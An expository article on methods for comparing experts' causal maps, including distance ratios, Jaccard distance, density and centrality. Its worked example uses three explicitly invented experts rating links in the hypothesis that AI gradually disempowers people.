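# Comparing experts' causal maps: measures of similarity, disputed links, and disagreement about gradual disempowerment by AI

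## Causal maps and the disagreement about gradual disempowerment

A causal map is a diagram of what a person believes causes what. It consists of concepts that can increase or decrease, such as unemployment or trust in the courts, and arrows between them. An arrow from one concept to another represents the belief that a change in the first changes the second. Researchers make a map for each person from an interview, a questionnaire or a text, then compare the maps to find where people's beliefs about a subject differ.

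Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step as AI takes over the work that society needed them to do. Experts disagree about it, and researchers often record such disagreements by asking each expert for a probability. A probability shows how confident someone is in a conclusion but not how they reached it. A causal map records some of that reasoning in a form that can be compared between experts.

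### Where the method comes from

Causal mapping began in political science. In *Structure of decision*, Axelrod (1976) introduced what he called cognitive maps, pictures of a decision maker's stated beliefs about a particular problem. Researchers made them by going through documents, including verbatim minutes of meetings, and turning causal statements into arrows. These stated beliefs may differ from what a politician thought, since minutes record what the politician chose to argue in the room.

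Management researchers took up the idea almost at once. In 1977 Bougon, Weick and Binkhorst published a study of a jazz orchestra in Utrecht. According to a comparison of mapping approaches by the company Causal Map (2026), they used interviews to settle on a fixed list of factors, asked each respondent which factors affected which and in what direction, then compared the individual maps and merged them into an average one. Colin Eden, Fran Ackermann and their colleagues preferred open interviews, and cared more about helping an organisation with a problem than about measuring anyone's beliefs. Pyrko and Dörfler, in *Using Causal Mapping in the Analysis of Semi-structured Interviews*, trace this second tradition to the psychologist George Kelly, who held that people make sense of the same event through different personal systems of contrasts. On that view, a map shows selected thoughts about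 one problem at one moment, and the person may well revise them after seeing the map. This is a reason not to treat the numbers on a map as fixed, since an expert may never have considered how strongly one thing affects another until a researcher asked.

*Comparative Causal Mapping and CMAP3 Software in Qualitative Studies* (Laukkanen, 2012) explains that the term "causal map" replaced "cognitive map" because people hold many beliefs that are not causal, and because psychologists now use the older term mainly for a person's sense of physical space. The older term survives in "fuzzy cognitive map", a version that the engineer Bart Kosko introduced in 1986, according to IEEE's *Fuzzy cognitive maps*. "Fuzzy" here means "a matter of degree". Each arrow has a number between −1 and 1 instead of the plus or minus used in simpler maps, and a computer can use the map to run a simulation. Most published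 causal mapping is still small and qualitative, according to Laukkanen, so it is better evidence about how particular people reason than about how many people share a belief.

### The hypothesis, and what a probability leaves out

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the hypothesis. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human labour and thought, so neglecting people for long damages the systems themselves. If AI takes over that labour and thought, both people's deliberate influence and the systems' dependence on them weaken. A loss of influence in one system then spreads to the others, for instance when companies that profit from replacing people spend the profits on shaping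 policy. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently and perhaps fatally. This process doesn't require any AI system to seize power or a sudden jump in AI capability.

That is a chain of causal claims, and a reader can accept most of them while rejecting one. Authors who foresee a similar outcome also disagree about what leads to it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart in which job losses leave people unable to afford to live, while Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, starts from governments that focus on visible crises.

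Suppose two experts both put the chance of gradual disempowerment at 20 per cent. One believes that governments listen to citizens because they need workers and taxpayers, and will stop listening once they don't. The other thinks need has little to do with it, and worries that people will let AI systems do their political thinking for them. The experts agree on the probability but not on the causes, so good evidence that governments will keep depending on taxes on wages would reassure the first but not the second. They would also spend a research budget on different things.

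Experts can also agree on the mechanism but give different probabilities. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that several of them assume uninterrupted technical progress. Someone who doubts that assumption could agree with every later step and still give a low probability, because they doubt that the process will start at all. A map of the later steps would not show this doubt.

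### Links, signs, weights and the matrix

A small invented example makes the parts of a map concrete. It has five concepts:

- S: AI does more of society's work
- N: states and firms need people
- A: people rely on AI for political information and advice
- V: citizens can press their government
- H: people steer society's direction

A link is an arrow from one concept to another, such as S→N. A plus sign means that the two concepts move in the same direction, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. The sign doesn't show whether the effect is welcome. Most people who believe in N→V would give it a plus, which also covers the bad case where states and firms need people less and citizens therefore have less power to press their government.

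In the example, the weight measures only the strength of the effect, from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong). Sign and weight together give a number from −3 to +3, where 0 means no effect. Dividing by three converts this number to the −1 to 1 scale used in fuzzy cognitive maps. Laukkanen notes that researchers have used weights for different things, including strength, importance and certainty. An expert might think that a link is probably absent but would be powerful if it existed, and a single number cannot record both opinions.

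A path is a chain of links that follows the arrows. Three paths lead from S to H: S→N→H, S→N→V→H and S→A→V→H. A path that returns to its starting point is a feedback loop, and it either reinforces the first change or counteracts it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a reinforcing loop in which economic power brings influence over policy, and that policy then generates more economic power. The five-concept example has no loop, although an arrow from H back to S would create one. Some other formal methods forbid loops. Osoba and Kosko (2019), in *Beyond DAGs*, consider this a serious weakness for social questions. They add that it makes experts' models hard to combine, because some experts tend to draw arrows in opposite directions between the same two concepts.

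Every such map can also take the form of a square table of numbers, a matrix, with one row and one column per concept. The row gives the cause and the column gives the effect. Here is the matrix for the first of three invented experts:

| From ↓ / to → | S | N | A | V | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | −3 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 | +2 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| V | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
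| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Row N shows everything that N affects, and column V shows everything that affects V. Column S holds only zeros because nothing in the map influences S, and row H holds only zeros because H influences nothing. *Maps for Managers* calls concepts with many outgoing arrows the "givens" of a map, those with many incoming arrows its ends, and those in between its means. Axelrod already used matrices like these, which are easier to compare than drawings. Two drawings of the same beliefs can look very different if one person puts the outcome at the top and another puts it on the right, but their matrices will be identical if the concepts are in the same order.

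### Three invented experts

The three experts and all their numbers are made up, and they stand for no real person. Each of them rated the same six links:

| Link | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S→N | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| S→A | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| N→V | +3 | +3 | +1 |
| A→V | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| V→H | +2 | +2 | +3 |
| N→H | +2 | +2 | +1 |

Expert 1 thinks that states and firms will need people far less as AI does more of the work, and that citizens get most of their leverage over government from being needed. The expert also expects people to turn to AI for political advice a little more than they do now, and the advice to help them a little. In this expert's view, being needed and having leverage over government each add moderately to people's ability to steer society. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues say about states.

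Expert 2 agrees with Expert 1 on five links but rejects S→N. This expert thinks states and firms will need people as much as before, however much work AI does. One possible reason is that earlier waves of automation moved people into new kinds of work, and this one may too. Another is that governments may always need citizens who pay their taxes and obey the law without constant force, whoever does the work. The map has a 0 in the cell in either case, so a researcher who wants to know the reason has to ask the expert.

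Expert 3 accepts that AI will make people less needed, but thinks this will have only a minor effect on what citizens can do and where society goes. This expert worries more that as AI does more work, people will rely on it more heavily for political news and advice, which will badly weaken their ability to press the government, their main means of steering society. Expert 3 therefore marks the link A→V as strongly negative, while the other two experts mark it as weakly positive. Informed people could plausibly reach either view, because an AI adviser can explain a budget to a voter who would never have read it, but can also influence which parts the voter hears about.

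Collecting the sign of each causal link seems worthwhile for a question about AI and political influence, where the sign itself is open to argument. Laukkanen doubts that researchers should collect signs at all, because they are often self-evident and would seldom distinguish one respondent from another. That may be true of subjects such as small-business advice, which he has studied.

### Fixed lists and free drawing

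The three experts rated the same list of links, so they produced fixed-list maps, which researchers call nomothetic. If each expert had instead chosen the concepts and drawn the arrows, the maps would be called idiographic.

A fixed list has the advantage of making comparison straightforward. As Markóczy and Goldberg (1995) write in *A Method for Eliciting and Comparing Causal Maps*, "Systematic analysis and comparison require systematic elicitation." If every expert has answered the same question about N→V, a difference between two answers may reflect a difference in belief, though the experts may also have understood the words differently.

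A fixed list leaves out any link its author didn't think of. A fourth expert might believe that AI will give governments much better means of watching and persuading their citizens. This belief is an arrow directly from S to V, which isn't on the list. The expert would rate the six listed links, and the comparison would omit the one this expert considers decisive. The matrix would also hide the omission, because it uses 0 both for a belief, such as Expert 2's answer for S→N, and for a link nobody was asked about, such as S→V.

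An obvious remedy is to ask about every possible link, but n concepts have n × (n − 1) possible links, which means 20 questions for the five concepts here and 132 for a map of twelve. Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown, in *Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field*, compared rating every pair with drawing freehand. Rating produced more elaborate maps, but participants found it harder, less engaging and less representative. Laukkanen reports that in this study the same people produced roughly five times as many links when they rated pairs. In his own work, pair rating also led respondents to claim more two-way links, many of them spurious, which he attributes to vague ideas or unthinking answers. If one expert rates pairs and another draws freehand, the differences between their maps could therefore easily come from the procedure.

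Free drawing avoids the many dubious links and can turn up a mechanism that no researcher had listed. But if one expert then writes "workers lose bargaining power" and another writes "the treasury stops depending on wages", someone has to decide whether both mean N. In Laukkanen's earlier *Comparative Cause Mapping of Organizational Cognitions* (1994), the researcher decides by sorting each person's wording into standard concepts. Whether the two experts count as agreeing depends on this judgement, and so does any number later calculated from the comparison.

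Management scholars have disagreed about whether freely drawn maps can be compared at all. Gerard Hodgkinson argued that researchers should replace them with methods that have at least some fixed component. The reply, *On trees and triviality traps*, argued that the objections did not undermine the criticized study on the questions it had set out to answer. Both positions have some merit because the right procedure depends on the question. A researcher can tell whether two experts give the same link opposite signs only if both have considered that link, but a ready-made list is a bad starting point for finding out what an expert fears most.

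Several procedures mix free and fixed elicitation. In one, each respondent picks the ten or twelve concepts that seem most relevant from a pool of about 50 prepared by the researcher, then links them. Nadkarni and Nah, in *Aggregated Causal Maps*, also combine the two, and they question experts individually so that nobody conforms to the group. Authors are still proposing new mechanisms for gradual disempowerment, so it is probably sensible to interview experts freely first, build the list from what they bring up, and then have every expert rate every item.

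Once they have the ratings, many researchers merge the maps. Osoba and Kosko average the matrices, and they show that the average tends to represent a subject better as the number of experts grows, provided that the experts resemble a random sample. But averaging can hide disagreement, because a +2 and a −2 average to 0, and so do the ratings of two experts who both see no link. Anyone studying a disagreement therefore has to keep the maps separate and decide whether to ask how different they are, where they differ, or which difference matters.

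## The distance ratio: how far apart two maps are

The simplest way to describe how much two maps differ is with a single number. Few researchers had tried to calculate one when *Measuring Differences Between Cognitive Maps* (Langfield-Smith and Wirth, 1992) proposed some measures and illustrated them with a managerial example. Langfield-Smith and Wirth wanted to compare different people's beliefs and follow one person's beliefs over time, and they hoped the numbers would give qualitative analysis a more objective basis. Markóczy and Goldberg (1995) improved the method. Their version is the distance ratio, and most of the later work described here either uses it or criticizes it.

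### Subtracting one map from another

To calculate the ratio, a researcher lists the concepts in the same order in both matrices, subtracts one matrix from the other cell by cell, and takes the absolute value of each difference. The ratio is the sum of these absolute values divided by the largest sum that two maps with the same concepts and the same scale could produce. It ranges from 0 for identical maps to 1 for maps that differ as much as possible in every cell.

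In the three-expert example, the weights run from −3 to +3, so two experts can differ by at most 6 on any link. Five concepts form 20 ordered pairs, so the denominator is 20 × 6 = 120. Counting only the six links the experts rated gives 6 × 6 = 36 instead.

| Difference on | Experts 1 and 2 | Experts 1 and 3 | Experts 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S→N | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| S→A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| N→V | 0 | 2 | 2 |
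| A→V | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| V→H | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| N→H | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 3 | 11 | 12 |
| Ratio over all 20 pairs | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.100 |
| Ratio over the six rated links | 0.083 | 0.306 | 0.333 |

Experts 1 and 2 are by far the closest pair because they differ on only one link. Most of Expert 1's worry depends on that link, so two maps can be this close and still lead to opposite conclusions. Expert 3 is about equally far from both of the others. Roughly a third of that distance comes from A→V, the only link the experts give opposite signs. The rest comes from differences in strength on links whose sign nobody disputes, and from Expert 2's zero.

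### What the parameters do

The formula has five parameters, which adapt it to different kinds of map. Schaffernicht and Groesser (2009), in *What's in a mental model of a dynamic system?*, set it out with these meanings:

| Parameter | What it sets | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | 1 rules out links from a concept to itself, 0 allows them | 1 |
| β | the largest weight a link can have | 3 |
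| γ | how to treat concepts that only one person uses | no effect, since all three share the same five |
| δ | an extra penalty when two people give a link opposite signs | 0 |
| ε | the number of signs a link can have | 2 |

Write c for the number of concepts that both people use, a for those that only the first uses and b for those that only the second uses. If the maps have no self-links, the largest possible difference in their printing of the formula comes to:

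(εβ + δ) × c(c − 1) + γ′ × [2c(a + b) + a(a − 1) + b(b − 1)]

Here γ′ is 0 if γ is 0, and 1 otherwise. The first part multiplies the number of ordered pairs of shared concepts by the widest gap two people can have on one link. The second part adds 1 for every ordered pair that includes an unshared concept, if at least one person had both concepts and so could have drawn the link. With five shared concepts and no others, only the first part remains, which gives 6 × 20 = 120 again.

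The choice of α matters least. Some researchers may want to allow self-links, for instance if they think distrust of the courts leads to more distrust. Allowing them in the example would add five cells to the matrix, raise the denominator to 150, and lower the ratio for Experts 1 and 2 from 0.025 to 0.020.

β and ε together fix the widest gap. When links can be positive or negative, the gap runs from −β to +β. If a researcher collects only strengths, as Laukkanen would prefer, ε is 1 and the gap is just β. This has an odd effect in the example. Without signs, Experts 1 and 3 differ by 9 points out of a possible 60, so their ratio rises from 0.092 to 0.150, even though the researcher has thrown away their sharpest disagreement. On A→V they now differ by 2 points, the same as on S→A.

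Researchers can use the penalty δ if they think a contradiction about direction is worse than the subtraction suggests, but it can also mislead anyone who reads the ratio by itself. Setting δ to 3 raises the sum for Experts 1 and 3 from 11 to 14, but it also raises the denominator from 120 to 180, because every link could in principle have had opposite signs. Their ratio therefore falls from 0.092 to 0.078. The ratio for Experts 1 and 2, who have no sign dispute, falls proportionally further, from 0.025 to 0.017, so the penalty makes Experts 1 and 3 look further apart only relative to other pairs.

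γ is the parameter that matters most for freely drawn maps. Suppose that one expert's map includes "trust in the courts" and the other's doesn't. With γ at 0, the researcher ignores every link to or from that concept. With γ at 1, each link that the first expert drew to or from it counts as a difference. With γ at 2, every link that the first expert could have drawn to or from it counts, whether or not they drew it. The reasoning is that someone who has considered trust in the courts and thinks it has no effect on elections holds a belief that someone who never thought of the courts lacks. That seems right as psychology, but it means that a single unshared concept can add many differences, most of them about links that appear in neither map.

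When weights go above 1, a link to an unshared concept still counts as 1 however strong it is, while two people can differ by up to 6 on a link between shared concepts. The formula therefore suits maps with plain plus and minus signs better than it suits the three experts' ratings.

### Links that nobody drew

Nobody rated 14 of the 20 ordered pairs in the example. Each of these pairs counts as 0 in both maps, so it adds nothing to the numerator but still adds 6 to the denominator. The ratios over all 20 pairs are therefore less than a third of those over the six rated links.

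A researcher should count the empty cells if the experts considered those links and rejected them. If all three had rejected V→S, for example, their zeros would be a real agreement, and leaving it out would exaggerate how far apart they are. But nobody asked them about V→S or the other unlisted links, so 36 is the better denominator here.

Extra concepts have the same effect as unrated links. Suppose a researcher adds five concepts to everyone's matrix and none of the experts connects them to anything. Ten concepts have 90 ordered pairs, so the denominator becomes 540, and the ratio for Experts 1 and 3 drops to 0.020. That is lower than the 0.025 that Experts 1 and 2 had with five concepts, though no expert has changed their mind. Experts 1 and 2 would still be the closest pair within the enlarged study, because all three sums would have the same new denominator, but comparing its ratios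 with those from the original study would be misleading.

This is a serious problem for freely drawn maps, because people typically connect each concept to only a few others. As the number of concepts grows, a larger share of the matrix is empty in both maps, so the ratio tends to shrink.

### Two textbook models

Schaffernicht and Groesser give an example of how far this can go. They work in system dynamics, a field that uses feedback loops to explain how companies, economies and other systems change over time. Its practitioners often try to improve people's understanding of a system, so they need a way to measure whether that understanding has changed.

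Schaffernicht and Groesser tested the measures on two diagrams from a textbook by Morecroft. The first, with 8 concepts and 11 links, is a general pattern called "growth and underinvestment", in which a company's demand outgrows its capacity. The second is Forrester's "market growth" model, which describes much the same process in more detail, with 13 concepts and 17 links. They imagined two people, each of whom had read about one of the models and drawn what they had learned. Since nobody drew these maps, the case tests the measures but isn't evidence of how people think.

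They matched concepts that corresponded directly, such as "demand" in one model and "customer orders" in the other, and found six shared concepts. The first model had two more of its own and the second had seven. They considered treating "growing action" in the first model as equivalent to a chain in the second that runs from revenue through the sales budget and hiring to the size of the sales force, but decided against it because it might bias the result.

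Only three links appear in both models. Each of the other 8 links in the first model and the other 14 in the second counts as one difference, which makes 22. Dividing 22 by the largest possible difference, 203, gives a distance ratio of 10.84 per cent. Schaffernicht and Groesser interpret this as a high degree of similarity, which matches their first impression.

The printed definition doesn't quite produce these figures. A recalculation gives a largest possible difference of 212:

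- Six shared concepts have 30 ordered pairs, on each of which the models can differ by 2, which gives 60.
- There are 108 ordered pairs that combine a shared concept with an unshared one.
- The first model's two unshared concepts have 2 ordered pairs, and the second model's seven have 42.

The sum is 60 + 108 + 2 + 42 = 212. Subtracting the self-links of the nine unshared concepts twice gives the printed 203. Correcting the sum lowers the ratio only from 0.108 to 0.104.

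The value of γ makes a much larger difference. Schaffernicht and Groesser state that they set it to 2, but a count of 22 differences fits a setting of 1. Here is what the recalculation gives for each setting:

| γ | What counts as a difference | Sum | Largest possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | only links between shared concepts | 4 | 60 | 0.07 |
| 1 | also links drawn to or from unshared concepts | 22 | 212 | 0.10 |
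| 2 | also links to or from unshared concepts that one person could have drawn | 156 | 212 | 0.74 |

The same two diagrams can therefore come out as nearly identical or very different depending on γ, a setting many readers would skip over. All three values are legitimate, since each reflects a different interpretation of what it means to leave a concept out. But a published ratio for freely drawn maps is almost useless unless the paper states the value of γ and the calculation uses it.

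The ratio of 0.10 is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks. The two models have 11 and 17 links, so if they had agreed on none, the sum of differences would have been 28 and the ratio 28/212, or 0.13. That is the highest ratio possible for models with these numbers of links. The actual sum was 22, and the ratio is low mostly because many possible links appear in neither model.

Schaffernicht and Groesser nevertheless had good reason to think the models alike, because they found the same four feedback loops in both. Sales pay for further growth, customers react to the company's performance, the company invests when it performs poorly, and its standards drift towards its actual performance. Each loop works in the same direction in both models, either reinforcing or counteracting an initial change, but none passes through exactly the same concepts. For example, the growth loop has two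 concepts in the first model and seven in the second.

Calling these the same loops is a judgement. Someone who required identical concepts would find no loop in common, and Schaffernicht and Groesser say that comparing loops needs more discussion. They also leave out a small extra loop in the second model as a by-product of how orders leave a backlog. Still, most people who compared the two diagrams would probably agree with them that the story is the same.

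They then point out that the distance ratio would hardly react if one of the loops disappeared. It could even move in the wrong direction. Suppose the person who drew the first model left out the link from "growing action" back to "demand". That map would lose the growth loop that drives its story, and the two maps would no longer describe the same process. But the second model doesn't have this link either, so with γ at 1 the sum of differences would fall from 22 to 21 and the ratio from 0.104 to 0.099, which would mean the maps had become more alike.

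### Counting the links in common

An alternative is to ignore the empty cells and calculate what share of the links in at least one map appear in both. The two textbook models have 11 + 17 − 3 = 25 different links between them and share 3, or 12 per cent. Subtracting this share from 1 gives the Jaccard distance, here 0.88, so by this measure the models are very different, whatever the value of γ.

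*Do social identity and cognitive diversity correlate in environmental stakeholders?* (Aminpour, Schwermer and Gray, 2021) used this distance as half of its measure. The researchers interviewed 33 stakeholders in the Western Baltic cod fishery, each of whom chose their own concepts and drew their own map. The researchers gave concepts with the same meaning the same name, then enlarged every matrix to include a row and a column for every concept anyone had mentioned. Enlarging the matrices doesn't affect the Jaccard distance, which excludes links that neither person drew, but it would have pushed all distance ratios towards zero if the denominator had covered the whole enlarged matrix.

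This distance ignores signs and weights. In the three-expert example, Experts 1 and 3 both gave nonzero weights to all six links, so their Jaccard distance is 0. Experts 1 and 2 share five of the six links, which gives a distance of 0.17. The ranking has therefore reversed, and Experts 1 and 3, who disagree about whether AI advice helps or harms citizens, are now the closest possible pair. Aminpour and colleagues were aware of this limitation and combined the Jaccard distance with a second distance calculated from the whole weighted network.

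The closeness measure, which some system dynamics studies have used, divides the number of links in one person's map by the number in a reference map containing every link from either person's map. In the textbook case, Schaffernicht and Groesser report 24 links in the reference map, which gives 46 per cent for the first model and 71 per cent for the second. The reference map should have 25 links, because the two models contain five different links that start from "performance" and the printed matrix has only four. The corrected figures are 44 and 68 per cent.

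These percentages don't seem to measure how close two people's maps are. The second model scores higher only because it has more links. Two people who each draw ten links, with none in common, would both score 50 per cent, since each has half of the 20 links in the reference map. The two scores can never both be below 50 per cent. Schaffernicht and Groesser recognised that the reference map might make readers uncomfortable, and tried comparing the models directly. The three shared links are 27 per cent of the first model's 11 and 18 per cent of the second model's 17. These figures make more sense, and the difference between them is useful because it shows that a small map can overlap more with a large one than the other way round.

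Schaffernicht and Groesser reviewed both methods and prefer the distance ratio when signs and unshared concepts matter. They also note that studies using one measure tended not to discuss the other. Signs matter in the dispute over gradual disempowerment, so the distance ratio suits it better. But the share of common links is a useful check on any low distance ratio, since it shows whether the ratio is low because the experts share beliefs or because their maps leave out the same links.

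### The same belief in more detail

People also differ in how many steps they divide a causal story into. Suppose a colleague of Expert 1 gives the same ratings but explains N→V in two steps: states and firms need people, so the treasury depends on taxes from wages, which lets citizens press their government. The colleague draws these two links at +3 each and leaves out the direct one, but still agrees completely with Expert 1 in substance.

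Their distance ratio, with γ at 1, is nevertheless 5/130, or 0.038. Of the 5 points, 3 come from the missing direct link and one each from the links to and from the treasury. Expert 2, who denies that AI will make people less needed, is only 0.025 away from Expert 1. So a difference in wording has produced a larger distance than a disagreement about whether the process will start.

*Mental models of dynamic systems are different* (Schaffernicht and Groesser, 2024) addresses this problem. Earlier methods relied on researchers fixing the level of detail before collecting the maps, but details they don't collect are unavailable for later analysis. If they collect details, people will supply them unevenly, and comparisons of direct links will then exaggerate the distance between maps. Schaffernicht and Groesser select concepts that appear at a comparable level of detail in several maps and replace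 each chain between two of them with one compressed link, which keeps the chain's sign and any delay. They illustrate the method with data from nine participants. In the invented case, compression would turn the colleague's two links back into N→V, and the distance from Expert 1 would be zero if the researcher gave the compressed link a weight of +3.

The sign of a compressed link is the product of the signs along the chain, so two minuses make a plus. Its weight is harder to determine, because the colleague might believe that each step is strong but the whole effect only moderate, and the two separate ratings would not show this. Compression also depends on someone's judgement of which details matter. If the two people disagree about the treasury step, a researcher who compresses it removes that disagreement from the comparison.

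Adjusting for detail does not always lower the ratio, either. In 2009, Schaffernicht and Groesser considered and rejected a merger that treats the second textbook model's chain from revenue to the sales force as "growing action". With this merger, the models share 4 links out of 21 instead of 3 out of 25, so they are more alike by that measure. The sum of differences drops from 22 to 17, but the largest possible difference drops faster, from 212 to 146, because there are fewer concepts. The distance ratio therefore rises from 0.104 to 0.116. Extra detail adds spurious differences, which raise the ratio, and empty cells, which lower it and so hide differences. In this case, the empty cells had the larger effect.

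Reversed arrows can cause a similar problem. One expert may think that citizens have leverage over government because they are needed, and draw N→V. Another may think that citizens with leverage make sure they stay needed, and draw V→N. The ratio counts this as two differences, just as it would if the links had involved unrelated concepts. *Mental model comparison*, a conference paper on current problems with the method, lists reversed links and intermediate concepts among the method's blind spots.

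Schaffernicht and Groesser (2011) made a more ambitious revision in *A comprehensive method for comparing mental models of dynamic systems*, extending the distance ratio to cover delays and feedback loops. They compared maps on three levels: their concepts and links, their individual loops, and the whole model. This produces several numbers instead of the original method's one. *Automating the comparison of mental models of dynamical systems* calls them the element, loop and model distance ratios, and aims to automate their calculation. Schaffernicht and Groesser later described a program for calculating them in *The SEXTANT software* (2014).

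The loop ratios should help compare maps like the two textbook models, which have different links but matching loops. They can't help compare the three experts' maps, which have no loops. They would matter for a map that includes the loop between economic power and policy that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Studying what such a loop does over time would require simulation.

### Comparing distances with other distances

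A distance ratio has no natural scale, so it is most informative when compared with other ratios that the same researchers obtained in the same way. In the cod fishery study, for example, Aminpour and colleagues sorted their 33 participants into five groups: fishers, people from tourism, people from environmental and other non-governmental organisations, managers and policymakers, and scientists. They calculated the distance between every pair of maps and found that the maps of two people from different groups tended to be further apart than those of two people from the same group. They conclude that bringing in people with varied roles also brings in varied ways of understanding the fishery.

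The comparison didn't depend on whether a distance of, say, 0.4 is large, because any peculiarity of the measure affected both sets of pairs. It may not have affected them equally, though, since a group that tends to draw larger maps could also get different distances. The distances also aren't independent of one another. Thirty-three people make 528 pairs, and each person's map enters 32 of them, so one unusual map can shift many distances at once. The two tests the researchers used to compare the sets assume independence, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

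The same approach would work for experts on AI. If a researcher had fixed-list maps from 20 economists and 20 computer scientists, the ratios could show whether the two professions think differently about gradual disempowerment or economists differ just as much among themselves. Fixed lists make these comparisons more reliable because every pair of maps has the same denominator. With freely drawn maps, the number of shared concepts varies from pair to pair, so one pair can appear closer than another merely because its denominator is larger.

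Langfield-Smith and Wirth also had in mind tracking change over time, which requires strictly consistent measurement. Doyle, Radzicki and Trees, in *Measuring the Effect of Systems Thinking Interventions on Mental Models*, complained that people who ran workshops often measured participants' beliefs one way at the beginning and another way at the end, so nobody could tell whether a difference came from the workshop or from the change of method. They insisted on the same questions and procedure both times, and also wanted individual answers and coders who did not know which condition a participant was in.

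In the study by Doyle and colleagues, students played a simulation game about long waves in the economy and explained, in their own words, what had caused the ups and downs in historical data. Before the game, most of them blamed outside events, and 80 per cent mentioned war. Afterwards, 52 per cent mentioned management decisions, which had not been among the ten most common factors before, but 68 per cent still mentioned war. The researchers concluded that the students had added the new explanation to the old one instead of replacing it. Schaffernicht and Groesser cite this work as an application of the distance ratio, but the results it reports are counts of how many students named each factor. A distance ratio alone could not have supported the researchers' conclusion, because it treats added and dropped links alike as differences.

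Small changes need even more caution. If Expert 1 rated the six links again a week later and moved three of them by one point, the ratio between the two sets of answers would be 3/120, or 0.025, the same as the ratio between Expert 1 and Expert 2. An expert's answers could easily vary by that much from one week to the next. Before claiming that a debate or new evidence changed someone's map, a researcher should ask some people to repeat the ratings without any debate or new evidence in between, to find out how much the ratings change anyway.

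Comparing ratios between studies is much harder to justify. A ratio of 0.2 in one study and 0.3 in another might reflect a difference in β, in γ, in the number of concepts, or in how much detail people supplied. *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?* (O'Neill, Keith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of learning and found that 13 of them measured changes in the structure of people's maps, typically against an expert's reference map. It cites a 2023 paper by Haque and colleagues, which found that different network measures can give inconsistent results for the same maps, and notes that the coding of concepts is sensitive to the level of abstraction. When experts themselves disagree about gradual disempowerment, there is no accepted reference map, so a large distance between two experts' maps is not evidence about which one is wrong.

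A single number also can't show where experts disagree, because different patterns of disagreement can add up to the same sum. An expert who agreed with Expert 1 about which links exist but rated three of them one point differently would be as far from Expert 1 as Expert 2 is. The ratio can fall a long way while the main dispute remains. If Experts 1 and 3 settled everything except A→V, their sum would drop from 11 to 4 and their ratio from 0.092 to 0.033, but they would still give that link opposite signs.

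## Density and centrality: comparing the shape of maps

A researcher can also describe the shape of each map separately, usually by how many concepts and links it has, how tightly the links connect the concepts, and which concepts have the strongest connections. These measures are easy to calculate even for freely drawn maps that share few concepts.

### The measures

Let n be the number of concepts in a map and m the number of links. (The capital N in the table is still the concept "states and firms need people".)

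| Measure | Formula | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | n | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Links | m | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Links per concept | m / n | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Density | m / [n(n − 1)] | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| In-degree of N | sum of absolute weights in column N | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Out-degree of N | sum of absolute weights in row N | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Centrality of N | in-degree + out-degree | 8 | 5 | 4 |
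| Complexity score | receivers / transmitters | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

A concept's in-degree is the sum of the weights of its incoming links, and its out-degree is the sum of the weights of its outgoing links. Both ignore signs, so a weight of −3 counts as 3. A receiver has incoming links but no outgoing ones, and a transmitter has outgoing links but no incoming ones. For Experts 1 and 3, S is the only transmitter and H the only receiver. Expert 2 rejects S→N, which leaves N with no incoming links and makes it a second transmitter.

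Some studies calculate density by dividing m by n² instead, which allows for links from a concept to itself. This would make Expert 1's density 0.24, so densities from two studies are comparable only if both used the same divisor.

*Fuzzy cognitive mapping in support of integrated ecosystem assessments* (Vasslides and Jensen, 2016) summarizes how researchers usually interpret these numbers. A dense map suggests that its author sees many ways to influence a concept. Many receivers suggest that the author has many outcomes in mind, while many transmitters suggest "top down" thinking, in which outside forces drive everything else.

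On that reading, Expert 2 thinks in a more top-down way than the other two. But Expert 2 has only denied that AI will make people less needed, which has nothing to do with hierarchical thinking. The interpretation of density is slightly better supported, since Expert 2's map has one path from S to H and the other maps have three. But density is a poor guide to the number of paths. If Expert 2 also believed that people whom employers need have less time to consult AI systems, and added a link N→A, the density would rise to 0.30, the same as for the others, but there would still be only one path from S to H.

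Experts 1 and 3 have the same density, links per concept and complexity, although they disagree about whether AI advice helps or harms citizens. This is common with a fixed list of concepts. Everyone rates the same links, so density depends only on how many ratings weren't zero.

### Centrality in the three maps

Centrality is more informative, because it gives a separate number for each concept:

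| Concept | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S: AI does more of society's work | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| N: states and firms need people | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| A: people rely on AI for political advice | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| V: citizens can press their government | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| H: people steer society's direction | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Expert 1's argument runs mainly through N, and Expert 3 cares much more about A than the others do. A reader could guess both from this table alone. Some people use high ratings more freely than others, so it helps to divide by each expert's total. N accounts for 33 per cent of the total in Expert 1's map, 28 per cent in Expert 2's and 15 per cent in Expert 3's.

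Expert 2's centrality for N is 5, which is higher than Expert 3's, but N's in-degree is 0 because nothing in Expert 2's map, including AI, affects it. This expert thinks that being needed matters a great deal in politics, but it plays no part in the expert's answer about AI. Centrality alone doesn't show this, which is a good reason to report in-degree and out-degree separately.

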